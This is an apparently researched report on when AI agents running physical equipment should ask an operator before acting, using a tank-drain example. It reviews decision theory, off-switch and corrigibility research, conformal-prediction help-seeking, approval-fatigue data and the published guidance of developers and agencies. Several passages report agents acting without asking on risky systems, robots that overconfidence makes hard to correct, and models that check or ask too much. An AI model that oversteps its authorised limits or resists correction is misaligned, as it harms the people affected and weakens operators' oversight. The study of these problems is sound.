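*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested whether models controlling a failed robot would choose a repair themselves or ask a person what had gone wrong. The person named the true cause 80 percent of the time. The stated penalty for asking ranged from 1 to 10. A model that chose well would have asked only when the penalty was below about 5.3, but none of the models did this. Qwen always asked, and Llama asked in only 19 to 29 percent of cases, even when the penalty was low. Cosmos asked between 11 and 89 percent of the time depending on the prompt's wording, but the penalty did not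 affect how often it asked.

At least one model did better in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026). The study gave seven models 324 simulated jobs with unreliable partners. In each job, the model decided three times whether to rely on a partner, check the partner's work, help or take over. The instructions stated the costs and the rules for how partners behaved, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 314 jobs (97 percent). The other six models did so in 56 to 82 percent.

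Most of those six checked too much. In 32 of the jobs, a check at the start wasn't worth its cost, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one job, a check costing 0.30 reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, and every model but GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. Often a check's result couldn't have changed the next decision.

Chu and Huang also looked for the gap that Bila and colleagues had found. They showed models pairs of partner histories and checked whether the models changed their choices when they should. Claude Sonnet 5 changed or kept its choice as the evidence required in all 36 pairs, but it made the best choice for both histories in only 86 percent. After a partner failed, for example, it correctly moved to a more protective contract but picked one more expensive than necessary. Giving models the exact probabilities for their partners didn't reliably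 help. With them, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors on one set of decisions but got three other decisions wrong.

At least one recent model can use evidence about a partner to make nearly ideal choices when someone has written down the costs and the rules. Operators supply neither, and what they want can change during the conversation. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, simulated users who phrase requests badly, lose patience and sometimes change their goal without fully saying so. Agents did better when they talked to these users, but still did far worse than agents that knew exactly what the user wanted. Sometimes the agent's own question prompted the change of goal. If an AI asks about the vessel on line A, the operator may decide not to drain tank 2 tonight at all, and an AI that expects only "A" or "B" as an answer could miss that.

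## When is asking worth its cost?

An AI that has estimated how likely the operator is to mean each of the two drain lines still has to decide whether to interrupt and ask. The choice depends on how likely its best guess is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how much the question would disrupt the operator's work.

### A rule for asking

Let p be the chance that the AI's best guess is right, meaning that an operator who knew all the facts would choose the same action. G is the gain from the right action, L is the loss from the wrong one, and c is the cost of asking, including the operator's attention and any harm from delay.

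If the AI acts on its guess, the expected result is pG − (1 − p)L. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it takes the right action and the result is G − c. Asking is better when

G − c > pG − (1 − p)L

which simplifies to

(1 − p)(G + L) > c

The left side is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by G + L, the benefit of turning a loss of L into a gain of G. The AI should therefore ask when p is below 1 − c/(G + L). With the scoring in Build What I Mean, this gives the 75 percent threshold from the previous section.

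For tank 2, suppose the AI is 95 percent sure of line A, because the day shift usually finishes such jobs by six and often forgets to update the log. Let G be 1, in arbitrary units.

| Situation | L | c | (1 − p)(G + L) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vessel may be open, and the operator is at the desk | 500 | 2 | 25.05 | Ask |
| Both lines lead to closed vessels, and a mix-up only means pumping some liquid back | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | Act |
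| The vessel may be open, but the tank is about to overflow and the operator is away | 500 | 100 | 25.05 | Act |

The AI is equally sure in all three situations, but before acting it needs to be 99.6 percent confident in the first, zero percent in the second and 80 percent in the third. No single cutoff, such as "ask below 90 percent," would suit all three.

Operators can also answer wrongly. If the answer is right with probability q and the AI follows it, then 1 − p in the rule becomes q − p. In the first situation, the question is still worth 0.02 × 501, or about 10, if the operator is right 97 percent of the time. An operator who says "yes" out of habit to "Line A, as usual?" is right as often as the AI's own guess, so the question is worth nothing. If q is lower than p, following the answer is worse than acting on the guess. An AI can avoid that by weighing the answer against its other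 evidence, but it has still used the operator's time.

The rule leaves out the option of doing nothing. In the first situation, asking has a value of 1 − 2, or −1, while leaving the tank alone has a value of zero if nobody minds. Asking is therefore the best choice only if leaving the job undone would cause a loss greater than 1. It usually would, since the operator presumably had a reason for giving the instruction.

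### Doing the reversible part first

In the third situation, acting is better than asking, but it still means a 5 percent chance of draining the tank into a vessel where someone may be working. When both options look this bad, the AI should look for another one. Here it can stop the tank from overflowing by shutting the inflow. Suppose this costs 10 in lost production while the operator is away, and asking then costs its usual 2.

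| Option when the tank is about to overflow | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Open line A now | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 500 = −24.05 |
| Ask and wait with the inflow running | 1 − 100 = −99 |
| Shut the inflow, then ask | 1 − 10 − 2 = −11 |

With the inflow and both drains shut, the tank is in a safe state, meaning it can stay as it is until someone decides what to do. The AI is no surer about the drain line than before, but it can now wait for an answer. The managers near Piper Alpha had a similar option. Shutting the inflow is reversible, but if it caused a loss of more than about 23, opening line A would again have the better expected result.

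Sometimes a safe action makes the question unnecessary. Line B is too slow to prevent an overflow, but on an ordinary night it avoids the vessel whether or not the log is right. Suppose its slowness reduces the value of the outcome by 4 if line A was available. The expected value of using line B is then 0.95 × (1 − 4) + 0.05 × 1, or −2.8. Asking an operator who is at the desk is slightly better, at −1. If asking reduces the value of the outcome by more than 3.8, the AI should use line B and tell the operator that it has.

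### The value of information

Decision theorists call the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned it into a procedure for language models:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
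2. It finds the action with the best expected result under those probabilities.
3. For each question it could ask, it imagines the possible answers, revises the probabilities after each one, and finds the best action again.
4. It averages the results over the answers, then subtracts the result from step 2 and the cost of the question.
5. It asks the question with the highest score, or acts if no score is above zero.

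A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the AI does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also counts answers that change what the AI has permission to do. An AI might be certain that the operator wants line A open and still need approval to open it.

Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. One test mixed animal guessing with diagnosis and rewarded a correct diagnosis ten times as much as a correct animal. They compared the procedure with simpler policies tuned separately for each level of penalty per question. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best simple policy was to ask until 90 percent confident when the penalty was lowest, ask five questions when it was moderate, and ask none when it was highest.

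The procedure beat the best simple policy at the three lower penalties per question without any tuning, but lost to it at the two highest. At the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored zero, so it was still asking too many questions. The models' probabilities were also less reliable for diagnoses, where the stakes were higher, than for animals. Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites earlier studies showing that the harm from an interruption depends on its timing.

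The value of asking first also depends on whether the user can correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes REVOIR, a method that simulates the user's likely corrections as well as the likely answers. When simulated users could correct wrong answers in a question-answering test with a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. The same reasoning supports announcing the level in tank 2 but asking about the drain line.

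In a second test, an assistant cooked for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When GPT-5.4-mini was given more reasoning effort on the question-answering test, it asked very few questions and its answers improved only slightly. The researchers think it used the extra effort on its answer rather than on deciding whether it needed to ask.

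### Horvitz's two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to office software. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can start a task. The paper's 12 principles include weighing the costs and benefits of acting under uncertainty, using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties, and timing services to suit the user's attention.

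His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if not. These invented values show how the choice works:

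| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |

If the probability that the user wants an appointment is p, doing nothing is worth 0.2p + (1 − p), asking is worth 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p), and opening the calendar is worth p. With these values, the program should do nothing when p is below 33 percent, ask when it is between 33 and 78 percent, and open the calendar above that. An unwanted question does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If its value drops from 0.7 to 0.5, the program should ask only when p is between 45 and 71 percent.

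Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. Shutting the inflow before choosing a drain follows the same principle.

When a user ignored LookOut's question, it assumed the user was busy, apologized and disappeared. That works for a calendar, where doing nothing leaves the user no worse off, but it would be dangerous in a control room. If a tank is still filling, the AI needs to know in advance which safe state to move to if nobody answers.

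### Why uncertainty gives a machine reason to defer

Horvitz's program estimated what the user wanted but took the value of each outcome as given. In an assistance game, the machine must also estimate how good each outcome is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot earns more reward if it learns what the person wants, so it needs no separate rule requiring it to learn.

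Such games are hard to solve exactly, so REVOIR and the CLIPS planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues both use approximations. Many early versions had around ten possible goals or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to an environment with about 10^400 possible goals.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple assistance game to ask when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person allows or blocks it. Suppose the robot is the AI in the first tank situation, and the person always makes the right decision:

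- Opening line A at once comes to −24.05, as before.
- Switching itself off comes to 0.
- Proposing line A and waiting comes to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0, or 0.95, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

With a person like this, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The robot lets the person stop it because the person's decision is evidence about the robot's own goal.

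The game differs from the rule for asking in two ways. Waiting in the game costs nothing, whereas a real question costs c. The person in the game can also only allow or block line A and can't suggest line B, so asking is worth (1 − p)L more than acting, instead of (1 − p)(G + L) more.

Real people also make mistakes. The researchers' example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They model a person who is more likely to err when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the value of the action follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

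Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises with the action's value. P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is unsure and the person has good judgment, and less when the robot expects a large gain or loss and the person often overrules it for no good reason. The same trade-off appears as q − p in the rule for asking.

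Later work has extended the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

### When the AI is too sure

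All of this depends on the AI being as uncertain as it should be. Suppose it believes that line A is right with probability 0.999, when the true figure is 0.95. It calculates the value of asking as 0.001 × 501, or about 0.5, which is less than 2, so it acts. On average it loses about 24 each time, because it has applied the rule correctly to the wrong probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise conclude that their robot is hard to correct if it is overconfident and not much use if it is underconfident.

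*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a robot's overconfidence makes correction impossible. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and the person communicates only by placing blocks. The shape the person wants needs the next block at the side, but the other shape allows it at the side or on top. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that the person wants the other shape, the person cannot stop it from building that shape. A block at the side is weak evidence of what the person wants because it fits both shapes, and a block on top fits only the wrong one.

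The robot in the example assumes that the person places blocks as if working alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose instead a robot that assumes the person is choosing moves to be informative. It treats a block placed at the side as a signal, since the person could have placed it on top if the other shape was the goal. The problem should be less severe in a control room, where an operator can say "not line A." But an AI that treats an unexpected valve setting as an operator's slip makes a similar mistake.

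Current agents also seem to ignore L. The rule implies that an AI should act less readily when L is higher, but Ji and colleagues found that coding agents were barely less ready to act on a shared or production system than on a contained one.

### Pricing a severe loss

A second objection is that nobody knows what L should be when someone could die. An L of 500 means that flooding an occupied vessel is 500 times as bad as a routine drain is good, and few people would accept that ratio.

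Often the exact value of L doesn't matter. With p at 0.95 and a question costing 2, asking is better whenever L is above 39, so anyone who thinks the harm is serious at all will choose to ask. If waiting costs 100 instead, asking is better only when L is above 1,999. In the third situation in the first table, the AI should act if L is 500 and ask if L is 10,000, and no measurement can settle which figure is right. In cases like this, the plant's managers have to make the decision beforehand.

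When the possible loss is very large, the AI also needs more confidence to act than anyone can verify. If L is a million and the loss from asking is 2, the AI should act only if its chance of error is below about 1 in 500,000. Even in the first tank situation, the chance of error must be below 0.4 percent. To show that with 95 percent confidence, the AI would need a record of about 750 similar decisions without a mistake.

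It therefore seems better to prevent the worst outcomes with fixed constraints, such as the standing order never to drain into a vessel with an open maintenance job, than to include them in the calculation. The rule can then cover ordinary losses, such as a late batch or a wasted hour, which a plant can price.

### Turning confidence into a decision to ask

A language model can report a probability for each option, but those numbers may not match how often it is right. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to correct for this. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a system that lets a robot decide when to ask for help:

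1. Researchers collect a set of example situations and label the correct action in each.
2. For each example, a language model proposes four actions, to which the system adds "an option not listed here." The model gives each option a probability.
3. The system looks at the probabilities that the model gave to the correct actions and finds a cutoff that nearly all of them reach.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the cutoff. If only one is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

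Suppose there are 19 past cases and the target error rate is 10 percent. The method ranks the probabilities that the model gave to the correct actions and uses the 18th highest as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.20 and the model now gives line A 0.75 and line B 0.22, both exceed it, so the AI asks the operator which to open. If the model gives them 0.95 and 0.04, only line A exceeds the cutoff, so the AI opens line A.

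The method guarantees that the options it keeps will include the correct one at least as often as the target requires. If the person always chooses correctly from those options, the robot also completes its tasks at that rate. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the robot then asks for help more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85 percent, a robot using Google's PaLM 2 asked for help in 67 percent of cases and chose a correct plan in 87 percent. In a version without the physical robot, the system using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also reached 87 percent but asked for help in 86 percent of cases.

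Ren and colleagues report that, across their experiments, their method needed 10 to 24 percent less human help than comparable methods without a guarantee. It still needed a lot of help, since a robot arm sorting toy food over several steps asked at least once in 92 percent of trials, although the target success rate was only 75 percent.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that a night shift could violate. New situations must come from the same mix as the examples, which is not true during an unusual start-up. The person must answer correctly. The text given to the model must describe everything relevant, so the model would not know about an open vessel missing from the log. The robot must also be able to carry out the action it chooses, and in the kitchen test it completed only 76 percent of tasks despite its better plans.

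The guarantee also averages over all situations, whatever the stakes. If 1 instruction in 20 involves an open vessel, an AI could get every one of those wrong, get everything else right, and still meet a 95 percent target. An AI for tank 2 would need separate examples and a stricter target for instructions that could hurt someone.

Some later work addresses these gaps. *AmbiK* (2025), a test set of ambiguous kitchen tasks, compares KnowNo with other conformal methods and mentions a successor that accounts for each action's risk. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes people answer its questions correctly, and presents a method that tries to ask questions people find easy to answer. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) studies the problem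 in surgery, where a misread instruction could injure a patient.

### What too many questions do to the operator

So far c has covered only the operator's time and the delay, but frequent questions also make the operator less likely to read the next one carefully. Control-room staff call a similar problem alarm fatigue, in which people who hear many alarms that need no action respond less to the ones that do. The figures below come from software development, so they are only indirect evidence about plants.

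The 93 percent approval rate that Ji and colleagues cite comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which calls the problem "approval fatigue." Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97 percent and describes a later experiment that tested whether people still notice a dangerous prompt. Partway through a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

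If the operator of tank 2 catches wrong guesses at these rates and never rejects a right one, then q − p in the rule for asking equals the catch rate times 1 − p. The question about line A, which was worth 25 with a reliable answer, is then worth much less.

| Operator | Share of wrong guesses caught | Value of asking about line A |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers correctly | 100% | 25.05 |
| Like testers early in a session | 17% | 4.26 |
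| Like testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.25 |

By the end, the question's value has fallen below its cost of 2, so it is no longer worth asking. That doesn't make it safe to open line A, so the AI needs another safeguard, such as using line B or having a second person look at the vessel. If the earlier prompts caused the decline, 50 trivial questions would reduce the value of every later serious question by about 3 units.

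These numbers warrant caution. Anthropic was making the case for auto mode, a feature that replaces most prompts with an automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. People who reach a 50th prompt may be tired from the length of the session rather than from the prompts. A plant operator who knows that a colleague could be in the vessel would probably do better than 5 percent, though this study doesn't show by how much.

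The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. An earlier version missed 17 percent of a small set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

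Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission prompts. Plans contain more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't prove that people read them more carefully. But the gap is a reason for an AI on the night shift to put its open questions into one short plan at the start. The operator would then see the AI's doubt about line A once, beside the log entry that caused it, rather than as the 51st request of the night.

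## What do developers and safety agencies tell AI systems to do?

An AI on the night shift would have general habits about when to ask, because its developer will have tried to train it in them. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should treat instructions, including what people leave unstated. Government security agencies have advised owners of industrial equipment on which decisions to leave to an AI.

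OpenAI issued a new edition of its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous edition in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. The October 2025 edition is therefore a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach, apart from a few changes that matter for equipment.

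### Filling in details without adding goals

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Hardly anyone would want that, even though it leaves the desktop clean. OpenAI tells the model to work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate. Sorting the files into folders depends little on such assumptions, because the user can move them back. Similarly, it is fairly safe to assume that the operator wants tank 2 drained to 60 percent, but not that the operator wants it drained through line A.

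When the user's intention is unclear, OpenAI tells the model to give an answer that fits several readings of the request or to make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions as needed. A model that takes actions should also minimize the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. It should avoid trivial questions by assuming users want what an average, reasonable person would. In a control room, a better standard is what a competent operator would want, which is the level in the procedure.

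The model may fill in details but not take on goals of its own. In OpenAI's example, a model helping someone through a conflict with a colleague can suggest what to say, but must never message the colleague itself. For tank 2, choosing between the drain lines is a detail. Adjusting the tank upstream to make the job easier is closer to a new goal, so the AI should propose it first.

A complete instruction can also be wrong. If the user seems to have made a mistake, such as forgetting a "not," the model should lean toward asking before it does anything with serious consequences. It should therefore still ask about "Drain tank 2 through line A" while the log shows the vessel open.

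The Model Spec also ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from developers, who build products on the model, then instructions from users. The night operator is a user, and the engineers who set up the plant's AI are developers. If the engineers enter the standing order against draining into a vessel under maintenance, that order outranks an operator's "line A" instruction.

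The maintenance log ranks lower, because text that the model reads through a tool has no authority by default. This protects against malicious commands hidden in web pages. The log is still evidence about the vessel, but a note in it such as "Do not use line A" isn't automatically an order. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 edition clarified that a model may sometimes treat such text as having implicit authority, if this matches what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The note about line A would probably qualify, but a note such as "Open line A at midnight" would be much more doubtful, since obeying it could flood the vessel.

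### Agreeing on limits before starting

In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for models that act in the world. One requires the model and the user to share an understanding of what OpenAI calls the model's "scope of autonomy", which covers the smaller goals it may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, and when it must stop for approval. This is broader than "scope" in the table of gaps because it also includes constraints and timing.

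In one example, a user asks the assistant to plan a business trip to London and "book everything." The assistant replies with a short list that includes three details the user hadn't mentioned (non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline for finishing the bookings) and asks for corrections before it books anything. The budget would fail She, Liang and Kang's provenance test if the assistant spent the money without asking, but proposing it does no harm if the user reads the list.

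An AI for tank 2 could propose a similar list: drain to 60 percent through line B, start now, and leave the upstream tank alone. One question would cover several details the operator left unstated. OpenAI warns that asking for confirmation of trivial actions could train people to approve everything. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands illustrated this problem.

Once the user has agreed to the limits, the model must keep to them even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI wants the limits in a structured record, with fields such as the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that software can enforce them. Each record also needs a time limit, after which the model stops acting until someone confirms a new record.

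If that time limit expires while line B is open, an AI that merely stops acting will let the tank drain past 60 percent. OpenAI does tell models to prepare for a sudden shutdown before they take irreversible steps, for example by making a backup or doing a trial run. For the tank, the equivalent would be to set an ordinary level controller to close the drain at 60 percent, and only then open the drain.

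### When nobody answers

Under OpenAI's rule on side effects, models should prefer actions that are easy to reverse and avoid unpleasant surprises. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The user clearly said "deleting," so OpenAI wants the model to check even some clear instructions with the user when the result is hard to undo.

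If the model still doesn't know what the user would prefer, it should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable in any plausible situation, and avoid significant risks that nobody has approved. This nearly settles what to do about tank 2 when the operator doesn't reply. Line B is acceptable whether the operator knew about the maintenance job, had forgotten it, or knew it was finished, though it may be too slow for an urgent job.

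However, OpenAI encourages clarifying questions only when the model is talking to a person. If other software will use the output, the model should produce exactly what the instruction requested, in the required format, even if the instruction is somewhat ambiguous. An AI that sends commands to a valve controller could easily count as the second case, even with an operator sitting nearby.

The rule about output for software is a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Model Spec, so the rule on side effects should take precedence if they conflict. But a model that can reply only with a valve number and "open" or "shut" has no proper way to ask about the vessel. In OpenAI's example of a coding assistant, the developer solves this problem by giving the model a separate function for asking questions. Engineers who connect a model to a plant should do the same, and decide where the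 question will appear and what happens if nobody answers it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's advice on side effects as considerations for the model to balance against finishing the job quickly and well. The advice deliberately includes no mechanical rule, so the model has to estimate the burden of asking a question (c in the previous section) and the harm from a wrong action (L). OpenAI also acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the model. An AI that doesn't know whether an interlock protects the vessel can't estimate L well.

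### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new edition warns against following instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful in cases the user didn't foresee. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own.

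OpenAI tells the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and to raise these when appropriate. The model must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. This guidance fits the operator who forgot about the vessel better than anything quoted from the older edition. If the operator has said "line A," the AI should remind them about the vessel and not quietly open line B, even if it is nearly certain they would switch after the reminder.

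Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the spec has a new subsection on how past conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. Mowshowitz adds that models should not generalize too far from this evidence or let it override the details of a request. The crew's habit of using line A is such evidence, so it may suggest a default but can't override an operator who asks for line B.

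The update also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, so a developer or user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but he consulted Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, and reports its answer that the change made no practical difference because users already had so much control. The change could matter in a plant if a supplier received complaints that the AI asked too many questions and told it to carry out commands without confirmation. The plant would then depend more on its interlocks.

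A related rule, still at the highest level, requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or test. Plants often run a simulator alongside the real equipment, and an AI that wrongly concluded it was connected to the simulator might open either drain without considering the consequences.

Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new examples because many have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The older promotional email example has a similar weakness, because archiving the emails has almost no downside. Line B takes longer, and OpenAI gives the model no guidance on how much extra time to accept for a safer route.

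### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. The January 2026 version explains the company's reasons at length and relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI sets out principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue.

The constitution asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. An AI that lowered tank 2 by one percent and stopped would be reading the instruction too literally, while one that also rearranged the night's production schedule would be reading it too liberally. The unstated standards here include the 60 percent level and the rule against draining a tank into a vessel where someone may be working. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to look for constraints that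 a complete-sounding instruction can omit, though it doesn't list where to look.

Anthropic also advises Claude that, on long tasks it carries out alone, stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, such as finding a way to send a question, making its choices clear and reversible, and working in the meantime. But it should take special care with potentially destructive actions, because pausing is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

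For tank 2, this leads to the same plan as the calculation in the previous section, which is to shut the inflow and then ask. The advice works only if Claude recognizes that opening line A could be destructive. Opening it is routine most nights, and nothing about the valve itself indicates that tonight is different.

Anthropic also expects Claude to act like a conscientious professional, who stays within what people have authorized and raises concerns when a plan seems mistaken, but respects their final decision. OpenAI expects nearly the same of its models. If the log confirmed that someone was inside the vessel, neither company's model should fully follow this guidance, because both companies also tell their models to avoid causing serious harm to people.

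### Guidance for industrial equipment

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in several other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and run physical equipment. They wrote it for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, so it deals mainly with which decisions to give an AI, and much less with how the AI should interpret what someone tells it.

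The agencies say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such settings, because they aren't reliable enough. The agencies want people to stay involved in important decisions and remain responsible for safety. They also want failsafes, so that a faulty AI doesn't disrupt critical operations.

For tank 2, judging whether the receiving vessel is closed is plainly a safety decision. Under this advice, a language model shouldn't open line A based only on its own reasoning, however confident it is. It could still find the log entry, tell the operator about it and propose line B. Before anyone used line A, a person or a separate interlock would have to confirm that the vessel was closed.

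It is less clear whether choosing line B is also a safety decision. The AI chooses it as the safer option and could be wrong. The plant's engineers could sensibly apply the guidance by deciding in advance that line B is always acceptable, or by listing the conditions under which it is. The AI would then choose among routes that people had already approved. Joo and Kim's software layer for an air-handling plant divided the work similarly.

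### The three texts applied to tank 2

None of these texts discusses a case like tank 2, so the entries below are inferences from their general advice.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic | The agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator gives no level | Use 60 percent and mention it | Use 60 percent as an unstated standard | Little bearing, if any level in the normal range is safe |
| The operator names no drain line but is at the desk | Ask, or propose line B | Ask before opening line A | A person or interlock decides whether line A is safe |
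| The operator names no drain line and doesn't reply | Use a route that is acceptable on any reading, probably line B | Take reversible steps and keep the question open | Use a fallback the plant has prepared |
| The operator names line A, but the log shows the vessel open | Mention the log and ask for confirmation | Raise the concern before acting | A person checks the vessel first |

The two companies differ mostly in how much they spell out. OpenAI specifies a record of agreed limits and a ranking of instructions, which a plant's engineers could check with software. Anthropic relies more on Claude to notice when an action is serious enough to justify a pause. Both leave the model to judge whether its own uncertainty matters. The agencies don't trust it with that judgment on safety matters, and this seems right for line A, because models in the earlier experiments were poor at asking questions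 when they were unsure.

The agencies' approach also has a drawback. If a plant left every choice that affects safety to a person, its operators would soon suffer from approval fatigue. None of the texts offers a way to calculate which choices to leave to a person. Under OpenAI's fixed rules, a model should also default to inaction when two of the highest-ranking principles conflict. That default suits a request to delete files, but a model that did nothing while tank 2 overflowed would repeat the mistake of the managers near Piper Alpha.

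### Do OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec?

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how well its models follow its Model Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations covering 225 specific requirements. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Replies that complied |
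|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The model that did the grading got the best score, and it may have favored its own answers. The researchers did check the grading instructions against human judgments of sample replies. They advise against reading much into the absolute scores because the test doesn't weight requirements by importance or frequency.

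For the tank, the test's main limitation is that it covers only text conversations. Guo and Wolfe write that OpenAI measures agents' behavior separately, with internal tests. The published scores can include cases where a model should have asked a question in a chat, but not cases where it opened a valve or deleted a file without asking. The test also has fewer than three conversations per requirement, and most involve simple, everyday requests.

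The scores also predate the October 2026 edition. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, reports OpenAI saying that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text and that it is exploring new training methods. OpenAI had earlier given several reasons for such gaps. Training can lag behind the document and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. For example, a model that has learned to ask before deleting files may still open a drain valve without asking.

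## What do AI agents do when instructions are incomplete?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to pause before a misunderstanding does serious harm. When researchers gave agents incomplete instructions and let them run commands without approval, the agents often went ahead anyway. In two large software tests from 2026, agents asked questions most often when the instruction left out what to act on or what to produce. They seldom asked when it left out a rule, and a more dangerous setting made almost no difference. There is much less evidence from working equipment, and it comes mostly from 14 runs on one air-handling plant.

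### Guessing at the target

UnderSpecBench, the benchmark that Ji and colleagues published in July 2026, has 69 routine software-operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task is based on a documented accident, security flaw or tool behavior. The tasks that destroy data, for instance, draw on GitLab's deletion of its own production database in 2017.

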